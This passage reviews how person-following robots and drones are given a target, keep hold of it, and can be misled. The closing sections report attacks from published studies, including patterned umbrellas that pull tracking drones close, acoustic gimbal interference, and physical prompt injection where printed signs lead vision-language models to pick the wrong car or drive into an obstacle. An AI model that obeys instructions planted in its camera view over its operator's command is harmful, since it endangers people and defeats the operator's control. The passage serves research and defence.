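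This kind of inference probably works best with a few well-separated objects, such as the six boxes in Gholami and colleagues' simulation. Walker, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn that predictions get worse when there are many possible goals, and that operators may then change how they steer just to signal which one they want. In their own interface, the operator points the robot's gripper at the goal.

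### Describing the target

Words are useful when the operator's hands are busy. *Follow Anything* accepted written phrases, such as "a blue whale", as well as clicks. SAM first divided the picture into regions without naming them. A second network, CLIP, converted both the regions and the phrase into lists of numbers, called descriptors, which are similar when the meanings are similar. The system counted a region as a match if the cosine similarity between its descriptor **r** and the phrase's descriptor **q**, **r** · **q** / (|**r**| |**q**|), was above a fixed threshold. Several regions can pass the threshold, so a phrase may match all the whales in view without specifying which one to follow.

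In newer systems, a single network takes the description and video as input and steers the robot. For *TrackVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one on 1.7 million examples and built EVT-Bench, a simulated test that most later systems use. Its three tasks are to follow the only person present, a person who fits a detailed description among distractors, and a person picked out by an instruction such as "Follow the first person you see" when others look identical. To succeed, the robot must finish 1 to 3 metres from the target and facing it.

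*TrackVLA++* (2025) added a memory for the target's identity and, in its best version, more cameras. *ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) returned to one camera and had the network choose from a numbered list of detected people before planning a path. *TrackWAM* (Gong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaced the description with a box around the target in the first picture.

| Work | How the system gets the target | One person | Distractors | "First person you see" |
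|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Description | 85.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| *TrackVLA++*, several cameras | Description | 90.9% | 74.0% | 55.9% |
| Ye and colleagues | Description, then a choice from a list | 89.4% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Description | 90.2% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Gong and colleagues | Box supplied by the simulator | 92.2% | 84.3% | 76.1% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the simulator supplies a correct box and the robot never has to work out who the target is. Gong and colleagues also list LightNav-0, which follows descriptions and reaches 82.6% with distractors. Small differences mean little, because *TRACE* (2026) reports a fault in the published scoring software, and correcting it shifts the results on the two harder tasks by several points.

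Finding the right person seems to be harder than following them. When Ye and colleagues gave their system the target's true position, its success rate among distractors rose from 73.3% to 81.5%. A controller with complete knowledge of the simulated world reached 85.1%, so better path planning could have added only a few more points.

Gong and colleagues measured the choice of target separately, by having models find the described person in the first image of each of 1,405 episodes with distractors. The best model drew an acceptable box around the right person in 96.4% of the images and chose the wrong person in 3.1%. A larger model succeeded in only 48%, mostly because its boxes were inaccurate, but it succeeded in 94% when it could choose among boxes drawn by a detection program.

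In this system, a tracker that relies on the camera alone cannot correct a wrong choice at the start. Gong and colleagues reran 29 episodes that had begun with the wrong person, adding simulated radio measurements of the real target's distance and direction. With these measurements, which in effect designated the target a second time, the robot recovered in 28 of the episodes.

### A description that fits two people

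If the guard says "follow the man in the blue jacket" and two men in the lobby are wearing blue jackets, the robot can follow the man who seems the more likely target, show the guard both men, or ask which one the guard means.

Following the likelier man takes no time and none of the guard's attention. Ye and colleagues' system has to do this because its list has an entry for "the target is not in view" but none for "more than one person fits". Even if the two men match equally well, it picks one without alerting the guard to the other. The list also has a fixed length, so if too many people are in view, the software keeps those with the largest boxes, which could exclude a man at the far end of the lobby.

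The robot shows both men with a number on each and waits for the guard to tap a man or say his number. This works even when the men are dressed identically and no description could tell them apart. The numbers have to move with the men, and the robot has to match the guard's answer to the picture the guard saw, for the same reason as with a delayed tap. The guard also needs a way to mark somebody the software has missed, such as drawing a box around the person, as DJI lets users do.

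Clarifying questions suit an operator without a screen, but general-purpose models seldom ask them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on a task where one partner tells the other to place pieces. With images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, the newer GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. All three asked more often when they were less sure of the answer, so a model that is confident about the wrong man will probably not ask.

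The wording of the robot's question also matters. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) prompts a language model to write one concise question that presents the available options. "The man at the desk or the man by the lifts?" is easier to answer than "Which man?" The method in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) also accounts for how much uncertainty each question would remove. If four people are equally likely to be the target, a yes-or-no question that divides them two and two removes one bit of uncertainty, half of the total. One that separates a single person from the other three removes 0.81 bits on average. The most informative question may still be a bad one if it relies on a difference the guard can't see on the screen, such as navy versus black.

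### Deciding when to ask

A robot that never asks which person the operator means will sometimes follow the wrong one, but constant questions are tiresome. *AmbiK* (2025) describes, among other rules, a simple one in which the robot asks when the gap between its two highest confidence scores is below a threshold. The developer has to choose the threshold, with no guarantee of how often the robot will be right.

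KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets its threshold by a statistical method called conformal prediction. For the choice of a person, a standard version would work like this:

1. The developer collects instructions whose correct answers are known, say 100 of them.
2. For each instruction, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the developer notes the probability it gave to the correct one.
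3. To be right 90% of the time, the developer sorts these 100 numbers and takes the tenth lowest as the threshold. In general it is the *k*-th lowest, where *k* is (*n* + 1)*ε* rounded down, *n* is the number of examples and *ε* is the error rate the developer will accept.
4. In use, the robot keeps every candidate whose probability reaches the threshold. If one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks.

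Suppose the threshold is 0.25. If the model gives the two men in blue jackets 0.48 and 0.41, and a woman in a navy coat 0.11, both men remain and the robot asks. If it gives one man 0.85, the robot sets off. If a developer wants 95% instead of 90%, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more often.

The guarantee is that the robot will keep the correct candidate at least 90% of the time, averaged over many instructions rather than for each one. It holds only if the instructions in use resemble the examples, so a threshold set in a quiet office may be useless in a railway station. The correct person must also be among the original candidates. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* points out that KnowNo also assumes people always answer its questions correctly. Even when the system works as designed, a guard who misreads the question can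 send the robot after the wrong man.

How developers score these systems affects how often the robots ask questions. *PACT* (2026) proposes a measure called Clarification Utility, which divides accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70, while one that asks at every second step and is always right scores only 0.67 (1/1.5). That may be reasonable for a kitchen assistant that sometimes fetches the wrong spoon, but it penalizes questions far too heavily for a security robot that follows strangers.

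### An individual or a description

A guard who taps a visitor on the screen picks out a particular person. If the guard instead describes him as "the man in the blue jacket," the machine has to find who fits that description. The difference hardly matters at first if only one man fits and the guard can see an outline around him, but it can matter a good deal once people start to move.

Gong and colleagues' robot uses words only once, to get a box around somebody in the first picture. Wang and colleagues' system processes the description again at every step, and Ye and colleagues' chooses again from the people currently in view, using its earlier choices as a guide. Suppose the visitor takes off his blue jacket just as another man in blue walks past, so that the description now fits the other man better. A robot that switches to him has followed the guard's words but left the person the guard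 meant. A tracker that started from a box might make the same switch, but in that case it would clearly be an error.

A click can also describe what to look for. In *Follow Anything*, the user could click on an object in the live video to select it, or click on a whale in another image to have the system look for anything similar. In one illustration, the system marked all four whales in view.

An operator can also describe a target before anyone matching the description has appeared, as in "follow the first man in a blue jacket who comes in". Like the instruction in *UnrealZoo* and EVT-Bench's "Follow the first person you see", this is a rule that leaves the selection to the machine. A high score on the EVT-Bench task shows only that the software applies the rule correctly. For the guard to designate the man in the doorway, the robot would have to show the man on the screen and wait for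 a tap, which requires the guard to be watching when the man arrives.

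## How does the robot keep hold of the target it was given?

Once the guard has tapped the visitor, the robot has to find the same person in every new picture, several times a second. If the software loses the visitor, the robot has no target and stops, which the guard will probably notice. An identity switch, in which the software mistakes somebody else for the visitor, is harder to notice because the robot keeps driving as before. Settings that make one of these failures rarer tend to make the other more common.

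### Searching each picture for the template

In single-object tracking, the part of the image that the operator marked becomes a template, and software searches each new frame for whatever most resembles it. Xie and colleagues write this step as a function:

*F*(**S** | **T**) = {(*xⱼ*, *yⱼ*, *wⱼ*, *hⱼ*, *sⱼ*)}, for *j* = 1 to *M*

A neural network *F* takes the frame with the template, **T**, and the frame to search, **S**, and returns *M* candidate boxes, each with a centre (*x*, *y*), a width *w*, a height *h* and a confidence score *s*. The box with the highest score becomes the target's new position.

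Suppose the visitor scores 0.91 and the other person in a grey coat scores 0.84, so the tracker stays on the visitor. If the visitor walks behind a pillar, the best remaining score is 0.84, and a tracker that always picks the highest-scoring box switches to the other person. To prevent this without rejecting the visitor, a minimum score would have to lie between 0.84 and 0.91, but the visitor's own score may well fall below that minimum when they turn round or step into shadow.

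People look different as they move, so many trackers add newer views of the target to their memory. This helps until a view of somebody else gets in, after which the tracker compares new pictures with the wrong person. Older designs have other weaknesses. Antonucci, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) point out in *Humans as path-finders for mobile robots using teach-by-showing navigation* that the tracker GOTURN compares each frame only with the previous one, so it fails when something covers the target completely. Another, TLD, can find a target again after a long absence, but it also produces many false detections.

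### Judging distance from the size of the box

According to Xie and colleagues, most real tracking drones steer by the box alone. The drone turns or shifts until the box is in the middle of the picture, then moves forwards or backwards until the box is its original size. A person's height in the picture is inversely proportional to their distance, so if the box was *h*₀ pixels high at distance *d*₀ and is now *h* pixels high, the new distance is

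*d* = *d*₀ × *h*₀ / *h*

If the visitor was 200 pixels tall at 10 metres and now measures 160 pixels, the formula gives 10 × 200/160 = 12.5 metres, and the robot moves 2.5 metres closer.

The formula assumes that the box always covers the same person from head to foot. If the visitor steps behind the reception desk and only their upper half shows, the box shrinks to 100 pixels and the formula gives 20 metres, though the visitor is still 10 metres away. The robot drives forward until the upper half alone measures 200 pixels, at 5 metres. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by making the box shrink.

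If the robot switches to another adult of similar height at a similar distance, the box hardly changes, so the guard can't tell from the robot's driving that it has switched. Many ground robots measure distance directly with a depth camera or a laser scanner. This avoids the error at the desk but doesn't make a switch any easier to spot.

### Predicting where the target has gone

People constantly walk between a robot and its target. Most systems bridge these short gaps, called occlusions, with a Kalman filter, which predicts where the target should be and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Gupta, Gideon and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation*, describe each person by a position (*x*, *y*), a heading *θ* and a speed *v*. After a short time Δ*t*, the predicted position is

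*x*_new = *x* + *v* cos(*θ*) Δ*t*, *y*_new = *y* + *v* sin(*θ*) Δ*t*

When the laser scanner measures the person's position, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. In one dimension, the rule is

estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the variance (the uncertainty) of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. With Gupta and colleagues' settings, *P* is about 0.15 for a person the robot has just detected and *R* is 0.1, so *K* is 0.6. If the laser finds that person 10 cm from the predicted spot, the estimate moves 6 cm.

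While the target is out of sight, the filter has no measurements, so it carries the estimate forward at the last known speed and heading. In this system, *P* grows by 0.05 or more at every step. After 20 steps, *K* is above 0.9, and the estimate will jump nearly all the way to the next measurement the software accepts. This is useful if the measurement comes from the target, but the filter does not check whether the legs detected by the laser belong to the target.

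Straight-line predictions also go wrong quickly. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 6.5 metres in five seconds. In that time they can turn a corner, while the predicted position continues straight through the wall. Gupta and colleagues' software drops the track after five seconds without a laser reading.

A wider view makes some of this guesswork unnecessary. Antonucci and colleagues built a robot that follows exactly in a person's footsteps, so it has to keep track of them round sharp turns. Its laser scanner covers all 360 degrees and continues tracking the person after they leave the camera's view. But the researchers consider it hopeless to recognise a particular person from a flat laser scan, so the robot still needs the camera to identify them.

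### Recognising the target again

After a longer gap, position is little help in telling people apart, so the software has to recognise the target by appearance, which is called re-identification. Eirale and colleagues found that simple colour histograms are still popular for this because they need little computing power. In the lobby, a histogram dominated by a grey coat would match two people.

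Newer systems convert the picture of each person into a descriptor, a list of numbers like those that *Follow Anything* used to match objects with phrases. In the system that Rollo, Zunino and colleagues (2023), in *FollowMe*, built, the list has 256 numbers. Before the robot sets off, the target moves about in front of the camera for a few seconds. The software uses two thirds of these pictures to calculate the mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ* of each number. The distance between a new picture **x** and the target is then

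*d*(**x**) = √[ (1/*D*) Σ ((*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*)² ], with *D* = 256

Dividing by *σᵢ* gives less weight to numbers that varied a lot while the target was moving. The threshold is the mean distance for the remaining third of the pictures, plus two standard deviations. From then on, the software takes the person with the smallest distance as the target if that distance is within the threshold. Otherwise, it reports no target.

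Suppose the threshold is 1.3. The visitor has a distance of 1.1 and the other person in grey has 1.4, so the software picks the visitor. Then the visitor takes off the coat, and their distance rises to 1.5. Both people are now over the threshold, so the robot loses its target. With a looser threshold of 1.6, it would follow the other person, who now has the smaller distance. Under a looser threshold the robot loses its target less often but is more likely to follow a stranger, and in this case no threshold selects the visitor.

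Rollo and colleagues chose a strict threshold because a Kalman filter can make up for missing the target in a few pictures, but a false match is hard to filter out afterwards. In their test with eight people, the software failed to pick out the target in about 9% of the pictures that included them. It accepted somebody else in about 4% of the pictures that did not.

The 4% error rate applies to each picture, and the robot processes at least seven pictures a second. If the errors were independent, the robot would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.96²¹) of accepting a stranger at least once in three seconds. Successive pictures look much alike, so the real chance is probably lower, but once the robot accepts a stranger, it is likely to keep accepting that person.

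Crowds make the trade-off much worse. For *TPT-Bench*, Ye, Zhan and colleagues (2025) collected 5.3 hours of recordings by pushing a cart with cameras behind one of nine students through canteens, markets and metro stations. In an average recording of six and a half minutes, the student disappeared from view 45 times, mostly for less than six seconds. While the student was missing, an average of nearly ten other people were in view.

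The best system compared every detected person with a continually updated model of the target. Its F-score was 66 out of 100 at the threshold that gave the best result. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of the target's appearances that it finds). With a threshold strict enough to exclude every false match, its recall was only 16%. This figure probably exaggerates the risk of following strangers, because it is averaged over several standards for how tightly a box must fit, and the strictest also counts a loose box around the right person as false.

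Template trackers did worse, with F-scores between 11 and 40. Two of them, STARK and Siam-RCNN, had almost the same F-score (39 and 40), but when no false matches were allowed, their recall was 0.9% and 7.7%. Results from easier recordings don't carry over. The system that scored 66 here scored 99 on an older data set in which the target hardly ever disappears.

Some of the failures would look strange to a person watching. After seeing the target from behind for a long time, the best system did not recognise them from the front, although it had seen their front earlier. In another recording, while the target was absent, it gave a bystander a score of 0.57, about as high as the target's own score.

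### When the lock moves to somebody else

*BindAdapt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured identity switches directly, using a camera that turns and zooms to keep one person in view. Over 480 test episodes made from panoramic recordings, eight trackers spent 8.1 to 14.6% of the time on the wrong person. In one dance clip, the target crossed paths with six other dancers, and a tracker called KeepTrack switched to a look-alike within four seconds, though its bounding box stayed steady and its confidence stayed high throughout.

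Many systems run a slower identity check alongside the tracker, and Wu and colleagues show that the check helps much less when its result arrives late. They ran the same check on the same picture and varied only when the tracker received the result. The tracker kept the target for the two seconds after two people crossed in 94.2% of 243 episodes when the result arrived one second before the crossing, but in only 56.8% when it arrived one second after. By then the tracker may already have stored the look-alike in its memory. A more accurate check could therefore make things worse if it is also slower. With their own method, which plans camera movements and checks together, the tracker spent 4.4% of the time on the wrong person, compared with 7.3% for the strongest alternative.

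Even a small risk of an identity switch at each crossing adds up over a journey. If the risk is 2% and the crossings are independent, the chance of at least one switch in 30 crossings is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At the rate targets vanished in *TPT-Bench*, a robot would face 30 disappearances in less than five minutes. Real crossings are not independent or equally risky. A colleague in the same uniform as the target poses a repeated risk, while a passer-by in very different clothes poses little. The *TPT-Bench* recordings include no hospitals or factories, where many people dress alike, so results there could be worse.

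Benchmark scores can overstate how reliably a robot keeps following its target. On EVT-Bench's hardest task, the robot in *ABot-N1* (2026) kept the target in view and within range 87.8% of the time, but its success rate was only 70.0%. *ABot-N0* (2026), which describes its predecessor, defines success as following the target for the full episode without losing track. The newer system improved the share of time spent tracking by 8.3 percentage points, but the success rate by only 2.7. *Follow-Bench 2.0* permits a temporary loss if the robot recovers, so a robot could follow a stranger for a few seconds and still pass. It includes pedestrians who look like the target only at its highest difficulty setting.

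After a silent switch, the guard's choice no longer determines whom the robot follows. This is accidental autonomous target selection, as it was when the software moved the guard's box to the courier. Knowing that the tracker was fallible may make the guard partly responsible, but the guard still didn't choose the stranger. The guard can still press the release button but has no reason to, and the stranger may not know that the robot is following them.

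Losing the visitor is less serious than following the wrong person, because the robot stops and the guard can designate the visitor again. Wu and colleagues' method therefore penalises time spent on the wrong person more heavily than time without a clear target. This seems right for most robots that follow people, though losses can be serious too. A robot that carries a patient's oxygen cylinder, for example, must not stop whenever a trolley passes.

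### A controller with four states

*Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*, Federico Rollo's doctoral thesis, describes a complete controller for following a person, along with two later improvements. The controller, which first appeared in *FollowMe*, has four states: steady, follow, wait and search. The robot stays steady until it gets the command to follow. It can then switch to wait or, if it loses the target, to search by turning on the spot. A closed hand means "follow" and an open hand means "wait". While following, the robot drives towards the target's estimated position, treats everybody else as an obstacle and stops if the target is within 1.25 metres.

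The software must classify a gesture the same way five times in a row before the robot obeys it. The Kalman filter keeps estimating the target's position for three seconds without a new sighting. At its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, the robot could travel 0.9 metres in that time, so the designers set the stopping distance at 0.9 metres plus 40%.

Ten people each tried the whole system once in a laboratory of about 100 square metres, usually with no more than four people along the route. Rollo and colleagues published plots of the paths but no count of lost targets or switches to another person, so the trials show that the system can work but not how often it fails. They found that recognition was worse when a strong light shone into the camera or when the target had not moved about enough beforehand.

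It's reasonable to ask a worker who wants the robot's help to move about for the camera, but a guard could hardly ask every visitor to do so. The thesis's first improvement removes this step. The software collects pictures of the people it has detected, the user picks one, and the model of the target then adapts as that person's appearance changes. The software also blacklists anyone it sees at the same time as the target, since they can't be the target.

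Rollo tested this version on 18 videos in which people left the picture, came back and changed their clothes. An ordinary tracker followed a person for an average of 21 seconds before losing them, in videos about three minutes long. The new software usually recovered the target within about a second of their return, though two recoveries took 6.5 and 12.1 seconds. It picked the wrong person twice. The videos averaged four recoveries each, so the error rate was between 1 and 3%, depending on whether a video with several people counts once or once per person. The 2% used in the sum above is therefore plausible, even in a laboratory. In ten further trials, a robot followed five people for a total of 837 metres without human intervention.

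A model that keeps adapting can forget what the target looked like earlier, which matters if someone puts a jacket back on. The second improvement retrains a copy of the recognition network during the journey, using both old and new pictures. In ten videos designed to cause this kind of forgetting, the software tracked the target for an average of 121.8 of the 122.7 seconds they were in view, up from 102.3 without retraining. The 121.8 figure is a best case because Rollo chose the training settings on the same ten videos. Other settings for the full system gave between 98 and 121 seconds.

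### Searching a map after a loss

Gupta and colleagues' robot uses a map to go after a person who has gone round a corner, where turning on the spot wouldn't find them. The operator tags the person once, on a dashboard that shows a box around everyone in view. A tracker called DeepSORT numbers each person and is meant to keep that number the same from frame to frame, while the laser scanner and the Kalman filter supply positions.

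When the robot loses the person, the software uses a map of corridors and junctions to list the paths they could have taken from where they were last seen. It assumes that people walk on the left, as they usually did in the test building. If the robot has a clear view of the corridor straight ahead, the software gives that path low priority because the person would be visible there. The person more likely took a side turning, so the robot heads that way until it sees them again or the search reaches its maximum length.

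The tests consisted of five trials lasting 20 minutes in total. The four trials with several people present included seven major occlusions, each lasting between one and seven seconds. The robot found the target again after five of the seven (71.4%), taking up to 10 seconds. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 36% to 92%. Gupta and colleagues report no comparison with the map switched off, and the filter alone can bridge gaps of up to five seconds, so it is hard to say how much the map contributed.

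The paper also reports five "ID-switches" and two complete failures to tag the person again. An ID-switch here doesn't necessarily mean that the robot followed a stranger. In one of the illustrated successes, DeepSORT gave the right person a new number when they reappeared. The five recoveries and five ID-switches could well be the same events, although the paper doesn't say so. It also doesn't explain how the software decided that the person with the new number was the target. If the software accepted them mainly because they were where the map predicted, it might also have accepted someone else walking down the same corridor.

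Neither robot could keep up with a visitor walking at an ordinary pace. Rollo and colleagues' robot had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and Gupta and colleagues' 0.4, both less than a third of that pace.

### Where the robots could ask

Both systems try to recover the target without the operator's help. The table shows what each does as a gap gets longer, and where it could prompt the operator instead.

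| Moment | Rollo and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Possible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target has just disappeared | Uses the estimated position for up to 3 seconds | Predicts the position for up to 5 seconds | None, since most gaps are short |
| The track expires | Turns on the spot | Drives along a likely path | "I have lost the visitor. Should I search?" |
| Somebody seems to match | Follows that person | Follows that person | "Is this the visitor?", with a picture |
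| The search fails | Stops looking after one full turn at most | Stops looking at the maximum path length | "Which of these people should I follow?" |

Asking the guard at every disappearance would be unworkable in crowds like those in *TPT-Bench*, because it would mean a question about every nine seconds. Asking when somebody seems to match the missing visitor is more promising, because this happens less often and is when the robot can mistake a stranger for the visitor. The pictures from which Rollo's user first picks a target could serve for this question too. But the robot can ask only if its software has detected that the target is missing. In the dance footage, KeepTrack switched from one dancer to another without ever reporting a missing target.

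## Can someone make the robot follow the wrong thing?

The tracking failures described so far were accidents, but people can also cause them on purpose. Even if the guard taps the right visitor and the robot sets off correctly, somebody can then interfere with what it tracks or how it moves. That person could be a bystander or the visitor, who may not want to be followed.

Interference can make the robot lose its target, switch to another one, or follow the right target at the wrong distance. Losing the target is usually the least serious of these, as it is when the failure is accidental. Someone who deliberately makes the robot switch has in effect designated a new target without the right to choose one. A robot following at the wrong distance can come close enough for someone to capture it, or hit the person it is following.

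### The umbrella that pulls a drone closer

In February 2026, Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine presented FlyTrap, an attack on drones that follow a person, at the NDSS computer security conference. The person being followed opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracking box shrinks from the whole person to a small part of the umbrella, so a drone that steers by the size of the box flies closer.

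The robot in the lobby made the same mistake at the reception desk, but it stopped once the box had grown back to its old size. Some of the umbrellas make the box keep shrinking as the drone approaches, so the drone has no such stopping point.

Xie and colleagues counted success at three distances: 9 metres, where a net gun can reach the drone; 6 metres, where projected light can confuse its depth cameras; and half a metre, where the person can hit it with the umbrella. They first tested their self-built drone without flying it. An experimenter carried it forward until the box returned to its original size, roughly where the drone would have flown on its own.

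With four trackers and seven starting distances, the drone always ended up within 9 metres and nearly always within 6. But the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some were already within these limits, and the half-metre results are more informative. Umbrellas with a fixed effect never brought the drone within half a metre, while those that kept shrinking the box did so every time on both of the trackers they were designed for.

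Xie and colleagues flew each commercial drone ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in 60% of flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80%. Both are very light drones that follow from about 2 metres. With only ten flights, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83% (95% Wilson interval). Xie and colleagues suspect that the two light drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on whether tracking is working. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones, so the pattern caused the effect, not just the umbrella hiding the person.

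### What the attacker has to know

The attack is designed for someone who knows exactly which tracking model the drone uses. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. They did not reverse-engineer the commercial drones they tested, and only one of their umbrellas worked on those drones. Umbrellas designed for one tracker generally had little effect on another.

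The attack was also weaker with a new person in a new place. On recorded video, the average score across trackers was 53.6% when the researchers had used both the person and the place to design the pattern, and 34.0% when both were new. The score averages over strict and lenient definitions of success, so 34% doesn't mean that one attempt in three would bring down a drone. Aim matters less, since the umbrella still worked when it pointed about 10 degrees off target.

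To test whether bystanders would notice, Xie and colleagues showed 200 people in the United States a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day. Of the viewers, 58% did not notice the umbrella and only 9.5% paid it special attention. Participants then compared the patterned umbrella with eight from ordinary shops. It tied for third most eye-catching, and ten people picked it as the most suspicious.

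The study is fairly good evidence that someone could carry the umbrella through a crowd, but weaker evidence about the attack itself. The attack worked better when the person crouched to hide their whole body behind the umbrella, and someone crouching behind an umbrella aimed at a drone would probably attract more attention than someone walking under one.

### When the drone belongs to a stalker

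Calling this an attack assumes that the person flying the drone is entitled to follow the target. Police departments in the United States already use drones that track people, and a suspect who captured one could escape and perhaps study it to defeat others. A rescue team could lose a drone in the same way. But stalkers can use these drones too, and then the harm comes from the drone following the target its operator chose. Xie and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about a man charged with stalking after allegedly using a drone to follow a woman.

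In its announcement of the research, UC Irvine (2026) suggested that people being stalked could use the technique to get rid of a harassing drone. Capturing the drone could help them more than hiding from it, because its flight logs may show who was flying it. But the umbrella would currently be a poor form of self-defence, because the victim would need to have a pattern that works on that model, notice the drone in time, and draw it towards themselves at speed.

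It would also be less useful against the police than against a stalker with a consumer drone. Xie and colleagues designed the patterns for distances under 20 metres, although some worked at 30 or 40. They mention a police drone with a zoom lens that can track a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away.

The researchers told the manufacturers about the weakness before publishing. A fix would protect the rescue team's drone and the stalker's equally, because better tracking software can't determine whether the person who selected the target had any right to. Protecting people from being followed therefore requires other measures, such as rules about who may choose a target.

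### Moving the lock to somebody else

A drone's camera usually sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses motion sensors to keep the picture steady. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to disturb those sensors. The camera swung, and the tracker switched from its target to another person or vehicle nearby.

In simulations with five trackers and two gimbal models, the attack made the tracker switch targets in 75.0% of trials and lose the target in another 18.6%. Without an attack, one tracker, SORT, switched in 11% of trials and the other four never did. On a real commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres, the attack caused a switch in 60% of trials and a loss in another 20%.

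For the flight tests, the researchers attached a small sound-producing device to the drone, so a real attacker would need access to it beforehand, for instance during maintenance. A loudspeaker also worked without touching the drone, but in that test the drone was on a bench and the speaker was about 10 cm from the gimbal. Li and colleagues think other equipment could extend the range beyond 100 metres, but they have not demonstrated this. They tested only scenes with two possible targets, so in a lobby with six people, an attacker might break the lock on the visitor without being able to choose the next target.

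The trackers designed to be more robust switched targets more often. SORT, which relies mainly on predicted motion, switched in 56 to 59% of the simulated attacks, while DaSiamRPN, which is designed to ignore distractors, switched in 93 to 97%. Li and colleagues explain that the robust trackers keep tracking something when a simpler one would lose its target. Ordinary tracking has the same trade-off between losses and switches. A buyer who chooses the tracker that loses people least often may therefore get the one that is easiest to redirect.

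### Signs that the robot reads

When a robot takes instructions in words, the model that interprets the guard's request can also read text in the camera picture. That text can mislead the model by giving false evidence about what something is, or by looking like an order.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave false evidence to CloudTrack, a system that lets a drone find and follow an object from a description. A detection program finds the cars in view, and a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, decides which one fits the description. The drone was looking for a police car, and the researchers put misleading text on an ordinary car.

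With GPT-4o, CloudTrack picked the wrong car in 92% of the images used to develop the text and in 91% of new ones. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 92.5% and 66.5%. Without the text, GPT-4o never made this mistake and InternVL made it about 15% of the time. All these scenes were simulated. In one example, the real police car had no markings and the decoy had a false marking, so a person who knew only the description might have hesitated too.

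False labels can also make a robot pick up the wrong object. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing the name of the requested object around simulated homes. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 test episodes. The robot stored the false label in its map of the room, so the mistake could persist even after the sticker was out of view or had been taken down. The robot's original detector was not susceptible, but Iranmanesh and Liu had modified the software so that CLIP, the network that *Follow Anything* used to match objects with phrases, could overrule it. The result shows what can happen in robots that rely on networks like CLIP, as many do, but not in household robots generally.

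Text that looks like an order can work even when the model's output identifies the danger. In another test by Burbano and colleagues, a small robot vehicle should have stopped for an obstacle. GPT-4o directed it to proceed in 4.3% of cases with no sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with the sign to one side. In one case, the model's output warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still directed the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports success rates above 80% in real-world tests, although the text has to be larger at longer distances.

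Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) found much lower attack success rates in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They gave three models photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables, baskets and one of 20 printed notes, and asked each model to plan what a robot arm should do. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

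The researchers split these rates into two parts:

success rate ≈ P(the model mentions the note) × P(it complies, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied with it in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned notes more often (52.1%) but complied less often (56.4%). Qwen did both less often. A model that reads signs well therefore may not be easy to mislead if it gives the operator's instruction priority.

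Vague labels never worked in this test, but notes that claimed authority succeeded in 57 to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. More detailed instructions from the operator did not help, and both models were most vulnerable when the operator had spelled out the sorting rule, apparently because the note could then replace that rule. Most of the notes tried to change where the arm would put an object. One was an instruction to pick up a carrot instead of the fruit. Gemini followed it every time with two of the three operator commands, while GPT-4o and Qwen never did.

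### What the defences stopped

One way to detect interference is to check whether the tracker's output is consistent with what a real person would do. Xie and colleagues tried three such checks. PercepGuard checks whether the box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector and checks the person's pose. VisionGuard checks for unexpected movements of the drone itself. The table shows how often the first two raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

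| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Patterned umbrella | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Patterned umbrella designed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

Both checks detected the original attack fairly well, but PercepGuard almost always missed the version designed to evade it. VOGUES raised an alarm for that version about half the time, but it raised one even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so an operator would soon learn to ignore its alarms in the rain. VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting the researchers tried, including ones so sensitive that normal tracking triggered false alarms.

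An independent measurement of distance looks more promising against the umbrella. Suppose the drone is 12 metres away and the box shrinks to half its height. The box formula then gives 24 metres, while a laser rangefinder would still read about 12. The drone could stop when the two readings disagree this much. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and not every sensor would work, since projected light can mislead a pair of depth cameras at close range. Distance sensing also would not reveal a switch.

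A minimum distance would prevent collisions, but only if the drone measures distance without using the box. It would do little to prevent capture, because a drone that normally follows from 2 metres could have a minimum of 1 metre, well within the 9-metre reach of a net gun.

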